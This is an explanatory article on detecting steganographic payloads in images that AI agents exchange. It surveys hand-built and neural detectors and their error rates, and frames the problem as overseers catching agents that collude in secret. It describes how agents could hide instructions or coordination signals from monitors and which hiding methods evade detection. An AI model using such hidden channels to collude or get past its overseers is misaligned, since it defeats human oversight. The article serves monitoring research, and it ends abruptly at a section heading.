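# Detecting hidden payloads in images exchanged by AI agents

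## Hidden messages in images and the task of detecting them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary so that only the intended reader notices it. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether an object, such as an image, carries a hidden message. Researchers call an ordinary image a cover image, an image with a message inside it a stego image, and the message the payload, which they measure in bits. The steganalyst does not have to read the payload, only detect it. Christian Cachin, a cryptographer at the University of Bern, says in Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* that once an adversary detects a hidden message, "the sender has lost the game".

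AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools and often dealing with other agents. They exchange mostly text, but now routinely exchange images too. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool return an image to a model as the bytes of a file. The protocol's documentation page *Media* gives a rendered chart, a diagram and a photo as examples. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an open standard for exchanging text, files and structured data between agents from different vendors. In the message format that Google Cloud documents, an agent can put a small image in a message or send an address from which the receiver fetches a larger one. Agents can also share material without messaging each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes shared memory pools, where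 one agent writes a finding and another retrieves it later. A screenshot in such a pool can carry a payload just as an attachment can, so whoever inspects the messages has to inspect the pools too.

An image has far more room for a payload than a short text. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of three million numbers, and a person would not notice a change of one step in most of them. A fifty-word message has perhaps a few dozen places where another word would work as well, and a reader may notice an odd choice. Metere (2026) states in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that images and audio have much more redundant capacity than text for the same amount of perceived content. A sender may not be able to use all of this capacity safely.

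### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the field its standard model in 1983. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape, but every letter between them passes through the warden. If the warden sees anything encrypted, both go into solitary confinement, so they must hide their encrypted message in an innocent-looking letter. Anderson also assumes, as cryptographers usually do, that the warden knows which hiding method the prisoners use. Their one advantage is a shared key, which is secret information that the warden lacks.

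Simmons had in mind a real case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each country had to make sure that the other's sensors were not hiding forbidden information in the permitted reports.

A monitor (a "warden" in the older literature) is passive if it only inspects messages and active if it also alters them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active monitors. Anderson recounts that they shifted the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording was a code.

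Anderson observes that the warden can detect hidden messages only with some model of what ordinary letters look like, and that the danger for the prisoners is that the warden's model may be better than theirs. Likewise, an image detector is in effect a model of ordinary images, and a hiding method works to the extent that its output fits that model.

In the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Schroeder de Witt (2023) applied the prisoners' problem to AI. The prisoners become agents that share a task, and the warden becomes an overseer who reads everything they exchange. With images, the sender is the agent that makes or forwards a picture, the receiver is an agent that opens it now or later, and the overseer may be a person, a program or another model.

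The prisoner analogy is not exact. Prisoners who committed a crime together had time to agree on a key, but two agents may never have had any earlier contact. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) points out that sender and receiver need to agree on a set of possible messages, a way of encoding them and a way of decoding them. They may manage this without talking if one choice is obvious to both. A shared secret is not strictly necessary either. Anderson showed that a sender who knows only the receiver's public key, which anyone may know, can still get a hidden message past a passive warden. The overseer may also have powers that no prison warden had. Motwani and colleagues consider a monitor that can read the agents' internal states and simulate their behaviour.

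Motwani and colleagues introduced the term "secret collusion" in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It describes agents that coordinate against the intentions of the system's designer and use steganography to hide the coordination. An agent's objective can be written as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* rewards the task itself (the return on an investment portfolio, say) and *h* covers side conditions such as not committing fraud. If collusion raises *g* whether it is open or secret, and *h* falls only when someone catches the agents, then secret collusion has a higher *J* than honest work. Agents might therefore collude secretly just by optimising a badly specified objective, without any intent to deceive.

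The argument depends heavily on its second assumption, that secret collusion carries no penalty because nobody detects it. If a monitor catches the agents with probability *p*, and *G* is the gain from colluding and *L* the penalty on discovery, collusion is worthwhile on average only when *G* is greater than *pL*. Steganalysis is one way to raise *p*. The experiments in the 2024 paper used text and GPT-4-generation models, whose steganographic skills were limited but improving. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a broader study of risks in groups of agents, still lists hidden signalling among them.

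### Instructions and signals

Two different kinds of payload matter in images that agents exchange, and they make different demands on the sender.

A hidden instruction is meant to make the model that reads the image do something. That model may have no prior arrangement with the sender. It has no key and has not been prompted to look for a message, so the payload has to work through the model's ordinary processing of the image. This limits the sender, but it also helps the monitor. Because the payload works without a key, the monitor can test for it by showing the image to a copy of the model and observing what the copy does.

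Sometimes the model reading an image, or a program running beside it, can decode the hidden message. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which a language model recovered harmful requests from innocuous-looking pictures and carried them out. The paper's benchmark, SADBench, uses 520 harmful written instructions to measure how often each hiding method's decoder recovers the text without error. On one collection of photographs, the best of the five methods recovered 98% of the messages exactly, and two recovered none. A single sentence can take up thousands of bits, and a few wrong bits spoil it. These figures measure how well a message survives when the receiver has the matching decoder, not how an unsuspecting model would react to the same image.

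A coordination signal is a payload that one agent uses to inform another. The receiver must know how to read it, and it can be as short as one bit, enough to distinguish "go ahead" from "wait". *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a clear example in which every permitted message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The warden decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected text and concludes that it conceals nothing. The receiver learns one extra bit from which form the sender chose. Two agents could signal in the same way by choosing between two equally good versions of a chart, and a monitor who examined the chart would find nothing wrong with it.

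Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending something or not sending it. A monitor can at best limit the rate of leakage. This gives real protection against the theft of a customer database, but only weak protection against a prearranged signal to begin, which can take a single bit.

### Where a payload can lie

The simplest place to hide a message is the file's metadata. An image file has fields for details such as the date, the camera or the software that made it. Text in those fields does not change the pixels, so pixel statistics cannot detect it, and the monitor has to read the fields or strip them.

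The classic way to hide a message in an image is to make small changes to its pixels, and steganalysis developed around detecting those changes. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary image are related in fairly regular ways, and embedding a message disturbs these relations. Newer methods change pixels in textured regions, where large natural variation makes the disturbance less noticeable. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) notes that modifying an existing image still leaves subtle artefacts. Detectors can use pixel statistics to find these payloads, and their accuracy depends on the size of the payload and on how much information the detector has about the source of the images.

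A payload can also lie in the visible content. The wartime censors shifted the watch hands because the time on the dial could be a message. The colour of a bar in a chart or the choice of one stock photograph over another could also carry a message. The pixels in such an image are no different from those in an ordinary image, so pixel statistics cannot reveal the payload. The capacity is small but enough for a coordination signal. To detect the signal, a monitor would have to check whether the choice of content made sense for the task, or whether the receiver's later behaviour varied with it. The payload can also be legible text, such as a line of small print in a screenshot that a person skips but a model reads. Software that extracts text from images can find this without steganalysis.

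The last place to hide a payload is in the random choices made while a program generates an image. Image generators start from random numbers, and a sender can let the payload determine some of them. *DTAMS* (2026) proposes one such method and contrasts it with older techniques, which modify a finished image instead of embedding the payload during synthesis. The stego image therefore has no original to compare it with. Detectors that use pixel statistics can still work if the payload skews the distribution of generated images. If the distribution is unchanged, the scheme has perfect security, meaning that no detector can do better than guessing.

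Jessica Fridrich of Binghamton University, who has worked on both hiding and detection, doubts that anyone will be able to hide messages perfectly in camera images and other human-made media, because nobody will ever have an exact model of them. She is less sure about generated media. "Everything depends on what will be typical," she says in the article, which Scientific American reprinted from Quanta Magazine. A generated stego image stands out less where innocent generated pictures are common, as they are among agents that produce illustrations all day.

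Schroeder de Witt drew a similar distinction in his talk. He said a monitor can generally detect traditional techniques, such as writing a message into the lowest-order bits of an image, but cannot detect schemes with a security proof. In 2023 he thought that the models of the day were unlikely to sustain these stronger schemes without external tools. That is less reassuring now, because in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents with web search and code execution built working covert channels, though in text rather than images.

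### Counting a detector's errors

A detector gives each image a score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. It can go wrong by flagging a cover image or by letting a stego image through. Take an invented stream of 100,000 images, of which 100 carry a payload:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stego images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cover images | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

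The false-alarm rate is the share of cover images that the detector wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. The missed-detection rate is the share of stego images that it fails to flag, here 10%. Although both rates are fairly low, only 90 of the 1,089 flagged images, about one in twelve, carry a hidden payload.

Many experiments report a single number instead. The F1-score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are stego images) with recall (the share of stego images that the detector flags), and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no errors. In the stream above it is 0.15. With the same two error rates, the same detector would have an F1-score of 0.94 on equal numbers of cover and stego images. Sun and colleagues report F1-scores on such balanced sets, which allow a fair comparison of detectors but are a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor would face. The AUC is the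 chance that a detector scores a random stego image above a random cover image, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It does not depend on the mix of images, but it covers every possible threshold, including many that would be impractical for a monitor. A detector with a high AUC can therefore still perform poorly at very low false-alarm rates.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of images grows. Steinebach, Liu and Ester (2019), in *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*, put the number of new images on social networks at up to 100 million a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about a million false alarms daily. Harmless additions to images can raise the rate further. Le, Graf and Franz (2013), in *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images*, warn that detectors mistake certain watermarks for hidden messages, and that the few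 real hits could be lost among these false alarms. To address the problem, Levecque, Klein and colleagues, in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, first fix a very small false-alarm rate and then detect as much as possible within it. A company's agents exchange far fewer images than a social network does, and if two of them collude, a large share of their images may carry payloads. The social-network arithmetic therefore doesn't apply directly to them, but the false-alarm rate is still the first figure to look for.

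None of these measures refers to what a person can see, and an image's appearance is a poor guide to whether a hidden message can be detected. In SADBench, a method called DeepMIH hid one picture inside another while changing the colour values by about 1.3 steps out of 255 on average, which left practically no visible trace. The best detector still reached an F1-score of 0.999 against it on a balanced set. People judge a picture by its shapes and colours, so they don't notice a one-step change in a pixel. A detector combines slight irregularities between neighbouring pixels across the whole image, and many small deviations in the same direction add up to a strong signal.

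An image with a hidden message can resemble its cover more closely and still be easier to detect. Two other methods in the benchmark, CLPSTNet and SteganoGAN, hid text from the same set of instructions in the same collection of photographs. CLPSTNet altered the colour values about half as much, yet the detector StegNet scored 0.98 against CLPSTNet and 0.89 against SteganoGAN.

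## Experiments with hand-built statistical detectors

Before neural networks became standard, researchers chose a detector's statistics by hand. They worked out how a hiding method alters the numbers in an image, found a count that the method changes, and measured how well that count separated stego images from cover images. Most of this work dates from 1999 to about 2015. Newer detectors are more accurate, but the older tests show most clearly what there is to detect, and a monitor can still use some of them.

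### Replacing the last bit

A greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), written with eight binary digits. The last digit, called the least significant bit (LSB), determines only whether the number is even or odd. In LSB replacement, the sender overwrites that digit with a bit of the payload. A pixel of 100 then stays at 100 or becomes 101, and a pixel of 101 stays at 101 or becomes 100. The same is true of 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 254 and 255, so replacement never moves a pixel out of its pair. Encrypted payload bits look random, so an overwritten pixel is about equally likely to end up at either value in its pair.

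Embedding evens out the two counts within each pair. Suppose the value 100 occurs 900 times in an image and 101 occurs 500 times. If every pixel carries a random bit, each of these 1,400 pixels is equally likely to end up at 100 or 101, so both counts move to about 700. If only half of the pixels carry a bit, a quarter of all pixels change. Then 225 of the 900 go up and 125 of the 500 go down, leaving 800 and 600. A payload that occupies a share *p* of the pixels shrinks the gap from 400 to 400(1 − *p*).

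Westfeld and Pfitzmann turned this into a detector in 1999. They used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts in each pair are from their average and whether chance could explain the difference. For a single pair, the standard statistic is calculated by squaring each count's difference from the average, dividing by the average, and adding the two results. If the pair's total were split between the two counts by coin tosses, the statistic would average about 1.

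| Share of pixels carrying a bit | Expected count of 100 | Expected count of 101 | Chi-square for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 500 | 114 |
| 25% | 850 | 550 | 64 |
| 50% | 800 | 600 | 29 |
| 75% | 750 | 650 | 7 |
| 100% | 700 | 700 | about 1 |

A low value is suspicious in this test, which is unusual for a statistical test. At full payload, all 128 pairs look like the result of coin tosses, which almost never happens in an ordinary photograph. At half payload, a value of 29 is too high to come from coin tosses, so the test does not flag the image. The monitor does not have the cover image for comparison, and 800 and 600 are ordinary counts for two adjacent values.

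The chi-square test does much better if the monitor knows where the message lies. A program that fills the image from the top row down leaves a region in which every pixel carries a bit, and the monitor can test that region alone. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, found the test very reliable in such cases. They wrote that it works against randomly scattered messages only when the message has about as many bits as the image has pixels. Westfeld, in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, later improved the test by combining pixel values into broader categories, so that it could detect about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images, where LSB replacement can store up to three.

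### Estimating the length of the payload

The next tests compared neighbouring pixels instead of counting single values. Fridrich and colleagues called their method RS analysis, after the "regular" and "singular" groups of pixels that it counts. In *Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis*, Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang (2003) developed a similar method and showed that it rests on essentially the same principle as RS analysis. Both methods estimate what share of the pixels carries a payload. The calculation is short enough to do by hand when each group has only two pixels.

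When two neighbouring pixels have different values, flipping the last bit of the second moves the values either further apart or closer together. Across all neighbouring pairs in an image, *X* is the number that would move apart and *Y* is the number that would move closer. The remaining pairs have identical values. The pair (100, 102) counts towards *X*, because 102 would become 103, while (100, 103) counts towards *Y*, because 103 would become 102. In a photograph, the brightness of the scene is unrelated to whether a pixel value is even or odd, so *X* and *Y* are nearly equal.

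Embedding a message upsets the balance because of those identical pairs. LSB replacement can change the pair (100, 100) to (100, 101), which belongs to *Y*, but not to (100, 99), which belongs to *X*, because it never turns 100 into 99. Smooth photographs contain many identical neighbours, so *Y* grows as some of these pairs move into it.

Take an invented image with 10,000 pairs. Before embedding, *X* and *Y* are both 4,000, and 2,000 pairs are identical. Of the pairs in *Y*, 1,000 differ only in the last bit. A payload in 20% of the pixels changes the expected counts to *X* = 3,900 and *Y* = 4,280, with 1,820 identical pairs. The monitor has only these later counts. It also needs *C*, the number of pairs that match in everything except perhaps the last bit. Embedding cannot change *C*, which is 3,000 here. With *N* for the total number of pairs, Dumitrescu and colleagues derive the equation

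½*C p*² + (2*X* − *N*)*p* + (*Y* − *X*) = 0.

For this image, the equation becomes 1,500*p*² − 2,200*p* + 380 = 0. The smaller solution is *p* = 0.2, which is the share that the sender used. The monitor didn't need a key, the original image or any training images.

RS analysis usually divides an image into groups of four pixels. It measures the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, then flips the last bits of some pixels and measures again. A group that becomes rougher is called regular, and one that becomes smoother is called singular. In a clean photograph, regular groups outnumber singular ones, since a small disturbance usually adds roughness. The method then repeats the count with a shifted flip, which swaps 101 with 102 instead of with 100. Both flips give nearly the same counts on a clean image. As the payload grows, the gap between the regular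 and singular counts shrinks under the ordinary flip and widens under the shifted one.

When a payload has randomised the last bits in a flat patch of an image, the ordinary and shifted flips affect the patch's roughness differently. If three neighbouring pixels are each 100 or 101, there are eight equally likely patterns. An ordinary flip of the middle pixel makes two patterns rougher, two smoother and leaves four unchanged, while the shifted flip makes all eight rougher. To estimate the payload's length, the monitor counts regular and singular groups under both flips, inverts every last bit in the image, and counts again. Straight lines fit the shifted-flip counts well, and parabolas fit the ordinary ones. The monitor extends these curves back to the point where the two flips agree, which corresponds to an image without a payload, and calculates the length from the distance to that point.

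Fridrich and colleagues first tried this on a photograph reduced to 384 by 256 pixels, raising the payload in steps of 5%. The estimated share of changed pixels was almost always within one percentage point of the true share. They also used three publicly available programs to fill 5% of the capacity of a larger colour photograph. This changed about 2.5% of the values in each colour channel, and the estimates ranged from 2.4% to 2.9%. The estimates were less accurate for a scanned photograph. They were already about 2.5% when the scan had no payload, and ranged from 10.3% to 13.8% when the true figure was about 10%.

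RS analysis can't distinguish an image with a payload from a clean one if the payload's effect is smaller than the normal scatter in the method's estimates for clean images. Across 331 greyscale cover images, those estimates scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. Fridrich and colleagues put the largest payload that the method would miss at 0.005 bits per pixel, for high-quality images from scanners and cameras. In a greyscale image of a million pixels, that is 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of plain text, which is easily enough for a hidden instruction. A coordination signal needs only a few bits.

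Dumitrescu and colleagues tested 29 images and found an average error of 2.3 percentage points in the estimated length. When they flagged every image with an estimate above 1.8%, they wrongly flagged four of the 29 cover images, a false-alarm rate of 13.8%. They missed 11% of stego images with a 3% payload and none with a payload of 5% or more. RS analysis performed almost identically. They also simulated a sender who avoided the smoothest parts of the image. This hardly helped the sender, as the missed-detection rate fell to 8% at a 3% payload and was below 1% at 5% and 10%. These are good results for large payloads, but 29 images are far too few to show whether a test could work at the false-alarm rates a monitor needs.

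Both methods also rely on the image resembling a photograph, but AI agents often exchange charts and screenshots. Fridrich and colleagues advised against using computer art, images with few colours or images of text as covers. On a flat white background, a simple count easily finds pixels that are one step off white. But the length formula can go wrong on a clean chart. Suppose a chart has light-grey grid lines with the value 230 on a white background of 255, and 2% of neighbouring pairs straddle an edge. All of those pairs fall into *Y* and none into *X*, so the equation gives a payload of about 2% when there is none. At a threshold of 1.8%, the monitor would flag the chart. Counting near-white pixels would be a better test for such images.

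### Changes that are harder to predict

LSB replacement is easy to detect because of its closed pairs, which LSB matching removes with a small change. When a program using LSB matching has to change a pixel, it adds or subtracts one at random, so 101 can become 102 as well as 100. This removes the asymmetry that RS and sample-pairs analysis rely on. In *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, Ker described LSB matching as much harder to detect than replacement, though his own detectors were far more reliable than earlier ones.

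Content-adaptive embedding made detection harder still by concentrating the changes in textured areas. A detector depends on how well it can predict a pixel from its neighbours. In a clear sky, the prediction may be off by one step, so a change of one step is comparatively large. In grass or gravel, the prediction may already be off by ten, which hides the same change. *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (Holub, Fridrich and Denemark, 2014) presented S-UNIWARD, a method that also avoids clean edges, where pixels are easy to predict. The smooth regions that gave earlier tests their best evidence now contain few changes, so the detector has to find a slight shift in the noisiest parts of the picture. However, texture remains visible after embedding, so a monitor who knows the method can estimate where the changes probably are.

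### The spatial rich model

Because no single count was reliable any more, researchers began collecting many at once. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) filtered out the image content and modelled the relations between neighbouring values in what remained. Their detector used 686 features, numbers computed from the image. *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) extended the idea into the spatial rich model, called "spatial" because it works on pixel values rather than on the compressed data of a JPEG file.

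The first step is to compute residuals. A residual is what remains of an image after subtracting its predictable content, and the simplest one is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour. In a smooth row of pixels with the values 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 1. If embedding raises the middle pixel by one, they become 1, 2, 0 and 1. The pixel changes by only one step in 256, but this doubles one residual and reduces another to zero. Some filters predict a pixel from its neighbours on both sides, and others from a small block around it. A change that is hard to see in one filter's residuals may stand out in another's, so the rich model uses many filters, both linear and nonlinear.

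The model then quantises the residuals by dividing them by a fixed step, rounding them and cutting off extreme values. Without this, there would be too many possible combinations to count, and most would occur rarely or never. If quantisation leaves five levels, four neighbouring residuals can form 5⁴, or 625, different patterns. The model counts how often each pattern occurs across the image and uses these co-occurrence counts as its features. It merges patterns that are equivalent by symmetry to reduce the number of features. In the example above, embedding removes one occurrence of the pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 and adds one of 1, 2, 0, 1. A single shift like this is uninformative, but thousands of them change the relative frequencies of the patterns.

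The full model has 34,671 features in 106 submodels, according to *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a software page from Fridrich's DDE Lab. A smaller version with a single quantisation step has 12,753 features. Fridrich and Kodovský used the training data to help select submodels, and found that accuracy levelled off as the model grew.

People designed the features by hand, but no one could set a threshold for each of 34,671 counts that way. Instead, a program learns how to weigh them from examples of cover and stego images. The usual choice was an ensemble classifier, which trains many linear classifiers that are weak on their own but quick to train. Each is trained on a random selection of the features, and the ensemble classifies an image by majority vote.

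### Error rates on BOSSbase

Researchers compared most of these detectors on BOSSbase, a collection of photographs. Holub and colleagues used a version with 10,000 uncompressed greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels, taken with eight cameras. They embedded a payload of fixed size in a copy of every image and trained the ensemble to distinguish the altered copies from the originals. Their error rate is the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates at the threshold that minimizes this average, so guessing gives 50%.

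Holub and colleagues tested the rich model against S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. Two later papers on neural networks, *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) and *Yedrouj-Net* (2018), give the rich model's error at smaller payloads too, for comparison.

| Payload (bits per pixel) | Bits in an image of 512 × 512 pixels | Rich model's error on S-UNIWARD | Source |
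|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26,214 | 40% | *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* |
| 0.2 | 52,429 | 36.6% | *Yedrouj-Net* |
| 0.4 | 104,858 | 18% | *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* |
| 0.4 | 104,858 | 19.8% | Holub and colleagues |
| 0.4 | 104,858 | 24.7% | *Yedrouj-Net* |

The three results at 0.4 bits per pixel differ by almost seven percentage points, probably because the experiments prepared their images differently, but error rates still clearly fall as the payload grows. *Yedrouj-Net* reports almost the same results for WOW, another content-adaptive method, with error rates of 36.5% at 0.2 bits per pixel and 25.5% at 0.4. Detectors using hand-built features for JPEG files did no better at small payloads. Against the JPEG version of UNIWARD, their error rate was about 13% at the larger payload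 and 43% or 44% at the smaller one.

Even the smallest payload in the table could hold more than 3,000 characters of uncompressed text, which is a lot for a hidden message, and the rich model's accuracy at that size was close to chance. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the message could run to about 2,000 words. Even then, if one image in a thousand carried such a payload and the detector erred 20% of the time on images both with and without one, only about one in 250 flagged images would contain a payload. None of these experiments tested a coordination signal of a few bits, which would be far smaller than the payloads the rich model already struggled to detect.

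The conditions also favoured the detector. Its training images came from the same collection as the test images and had payloads of the same size hidden by the same method. Holub and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement does not correspond to real use. It allows a fair comparison of hiding methods, but a monitor who doesn't know the method or payload size would usually do worse.

An early version of S-UNIWARD shows how much a detector can gain from knowing the embedding method. One badly chosen setting made the probability that a pixel would be changed alternate between high and low in narrow streaks. Holub and colleagues estimated those probabilities from the suspect image itself, then compared residuals where changes were likely with residuals where they were unlikely. At 0.4 bits per pixel, this test had an error rate of 2% with only 63 features, while the full rich model had an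 error rate of 20% with more than 500 times as many. After they corrected the setting, the small test's error rate rose to 45%, while the rich model's barely changed. A test that detects one flaw extremely well can become almost useless once the sender fixes that flaw, and a monitor of AI agents may not know which embedding method to expect.

### What these detectors still offer

For LSB replacement, the old counting tests remain a sensible first check. Sample-pairs analysis counts pairs and solves one quadratic equation, which takes so little computation that a monitor can run it on every photograph that agents exchange. It needs no training data, which matters when a new agent system has produced only a few images. However, in *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models*, Kodovský and Fridrich trained estimators of payload length on rich-model features, and these were more accurate than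 the earlier estimators, even on LSB replacement.

The rich model is slower because it computes tens of thousands of features, and its classifier needs examples of the hiding method. But training it takes little computation compared with training a large neural network, and a few thousand images were enough for the published experiments. *Modeling and Extending the Ensemble Classifier for Steganalysis of Digital Images* replaced the ensemble's majority vote with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the classifiers' combined output is for a cover image and for a stego image. The designer can then fix the false-alarm rate in advance, provided that the statistical model holds for the images being tested.

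A person can also check the verdict of a simple test. An investigator can recount *X* and *Y*, confirm the imbalance and see how it leads to an estimated payload of 20%. The rich model's verdict is much harder to check. A person can say what each of its 34,671 counts means, but cannot easily explain why their weighted sum crossed the threshold. Butora argues in a doctoral dissertation that detectors trained on hand-crafted features are black boxes too, because the analyst learns little about which part of the image or of the embedding method revealed the message.

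Hand-built features could also complement a neural network. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* (2016) describes a method that chooses between a network and the rich model for each image and makes fewer errors than either detector alone. At 0.4 bits per pixel, its error on S-UNIWARD was 14.8%. Sun and colleagues still included the rich model in their 2026 benchmark. The rich model's main structural weakness is that it adds up patterns over the whole image, so a few revealing changes in one corner can be lost among hundreds of thousands of ordinary residuals. In a doctoral dissertation on why neural networks overtook feature-based detectors, Yousfi points to the networks' ability to use such localised traces.

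## Experiments with learned detectors

A learned detector is a neural network that learns from examples which image statistics to use. It is trained on thousands of cover and stego images, and training adjusts its filters until its output separates the two groups. People still choose the network's structure, and the usual structure for recognising objects in photographs does poorly at steganalysis.

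### From object recognition to steganalysis

A network that recognises cats must give the same answer when a photograph becomes slightly noisier, so training makes it insensitive to the kind of change that embedding makes. Object classifiers also shrink the image in their early layers, by averaging neighbouring values or skipping positions, since a cat is still recognisable at a quarter of the resolution. For example, four neighbouring pixels with values 100, 102, 101 and 101 average 101. If embedding raises one of them by 1 and lowers another by 1, the average is still 101, so the change does not reach the later layers.

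The first layers of steganalysis networks subtract the image content by computing residuals with high-pass filters, much as the rich model does. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known three-by-three filter of this kind. The filter adds twice the value of each of the four side neighbours, subtracts the four corners and four times the centre, and divides the result by four. The output is zero where the patch is flat or where brightness rises steadily from one side to the other. If embedding raises the centre pixel of such a patch by one, the output becomes −1, however bright the patch is.

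In most of these networks, the second block of layers still produces maps as large as the image, as Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) note in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*. The networks condense each map only near the end, usually into its average. SiaStegNet, one of the stronger networks, also keeps the minimum, maximum and variance. The maximum preserves a strong response in one corner that an average would dilute.

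Training uses pairs of images, each a cover image and its stego copy. Both show the same scene, so the content cannot help the network tell them apart. The remaining difference can be too faint to learn from. Planolles and colleagues could not get SiaStegNet or another network, ZhuNet, to learn from their images at all, probably because of unsuitable settings. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, began training with a large payload and reduced it in two steps, so their network could start on easier examples.

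XuNet, from 2016, was one of the first widely used networks. It put high-pass filtering in front of layers designed to amplify faint traces. SRNet was deeper and learned more of its filters from data, with fewer hand-built parts. Researchers then returned to an object classifier, EfficientNet, which was already trained on ordinary photographs and needed only further training on cover and stego images. Giboulot and colleagues made one change to its structure so that the first layer processed every position instead of every other one.

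They tested it on J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of UNIWARD, with a payload of 0.3 bits per coefficient. A JPEG file stores these coefficients, and a program reconstructs the pixels from them. When the training and test photographs came from the same camera, the error rate, averaged as in the BOSSbase tests, ranged from 1.6% to 16.8% across five cameras.

Two public contests, both called ALASKA, had by then tested detectors on deliberately varied photographs. According to Abecidan and colleagues, the ALASKA collection contains 80,000 images from 479 camera sensors. Giboulot and colleagues report that deep networks performed extremely well in both contests, with quite low false-alarm rates. Later experiments found that networks still could not cope with images from every source, despite these results.

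### SADBench: detection with matched training

Sun and colleagues tested eight detectors against twelve hiding methods in SADBench. Seven of the methods hide images, and the other five hide text. The hidden images were 10,000 memes from a collection of hateful memes. The cover images were 7,200 photographs from ALASKA2 (the second contest's collection) and a set of high-quality photographs called DIV2K.

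In the main test, each detector trained on images from one hiding method and one collection, then classified new images of the same kind. The table shows F1-scores averaged over the seven image-hiding methods and the five text-hiding methods.

| Detector | Hidden images, ALASKA2 | Hidden images, DIV2K | Hidden text, ALASKA2 | Hidden text, DIV2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiaStegNet | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
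| StegNet | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.941 | 0.923 |
| XuNet | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.902 | 0.872 |
| YeNet | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.836 |
| ZhuNet | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.895 | 0.690 |
| SRNet | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.643 |
| Rich model | 0.796 | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.597 |

The low F1-scores are worse than they look, because a detector that flagged every image in a balanced set would score 0.67. The rich model's F1-score of 0.581 on hidden text in ALASKA2 corresponds to an average accuracy of 56%, only a little better than guessing.

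SRNet ranked near the bottom, which is surprising because it is newer than XuNet and researchers had regarded it as an advance. Its scores also varied widely. On ALASKA2, its AUC was 0.998 against the text-hiding method HiDDeN but exactly 0.500, or chance level, against the image-hiding method DeepMIH, where XuNet reached 0.995. SRNet probably failed to train in some of these tests, so the table is only weak evidence against its design.

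The rich model may also be better than SADBench suggests. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, Mallet and Bas (2026) combined its features with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, instead of the usual ensemble. They used 2,500 stego images for each hiding method and an equal number of covers. Their detector was 99.9% accurate on DeepMIH and 99.0% accurate on the related method HiNet, compared with 52% and 84% for Sun and colleagues' version of the rich model. The two groups used different photographs and different classifiers, and either difference could explain the gap. Neural networks may have only a small advantage over hand-built features, at least for detecting hidden pictures.

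Mallet and Bas also found out why pictures hidden in this way are so easy to detect. HiNet's changes to the cover correlate strongly with the coarse shapes of the hidden picture, so the stego image is roughly a mixture of two pictures. Independent component analysis, a technique that can separate two voices in a recording, can partly separate the two pictures. A detector that described the separated parts with only eight numbers was 80% to 85% accurate on three methods of HiNet's type, and 62% and 75% accurate on two methods that work differently.

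Another weakness of HiNet is that it uses no secret key. Anyone with the trained network can extract the hidden picture, so a monitor who suspects HiNet can run its decoder and look at the result.

Developers of hiding methods often test them against much weaker detectors. *StegGNN* (2026) reports that StegExpose, an open-source detection program, had an AUC of 0.56 against its new method, and cites a figure of 0.51 for HiNet. Both are close to guessing. In SADBench, however, six of the seven neural networks had an AUC of 1.000 against HiNet on ALASKA2. Evading StegExpose is evidence that a method does more than replace the last bits of pixels, but only weak evidence that it would evade a trained network.

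### What detection costs

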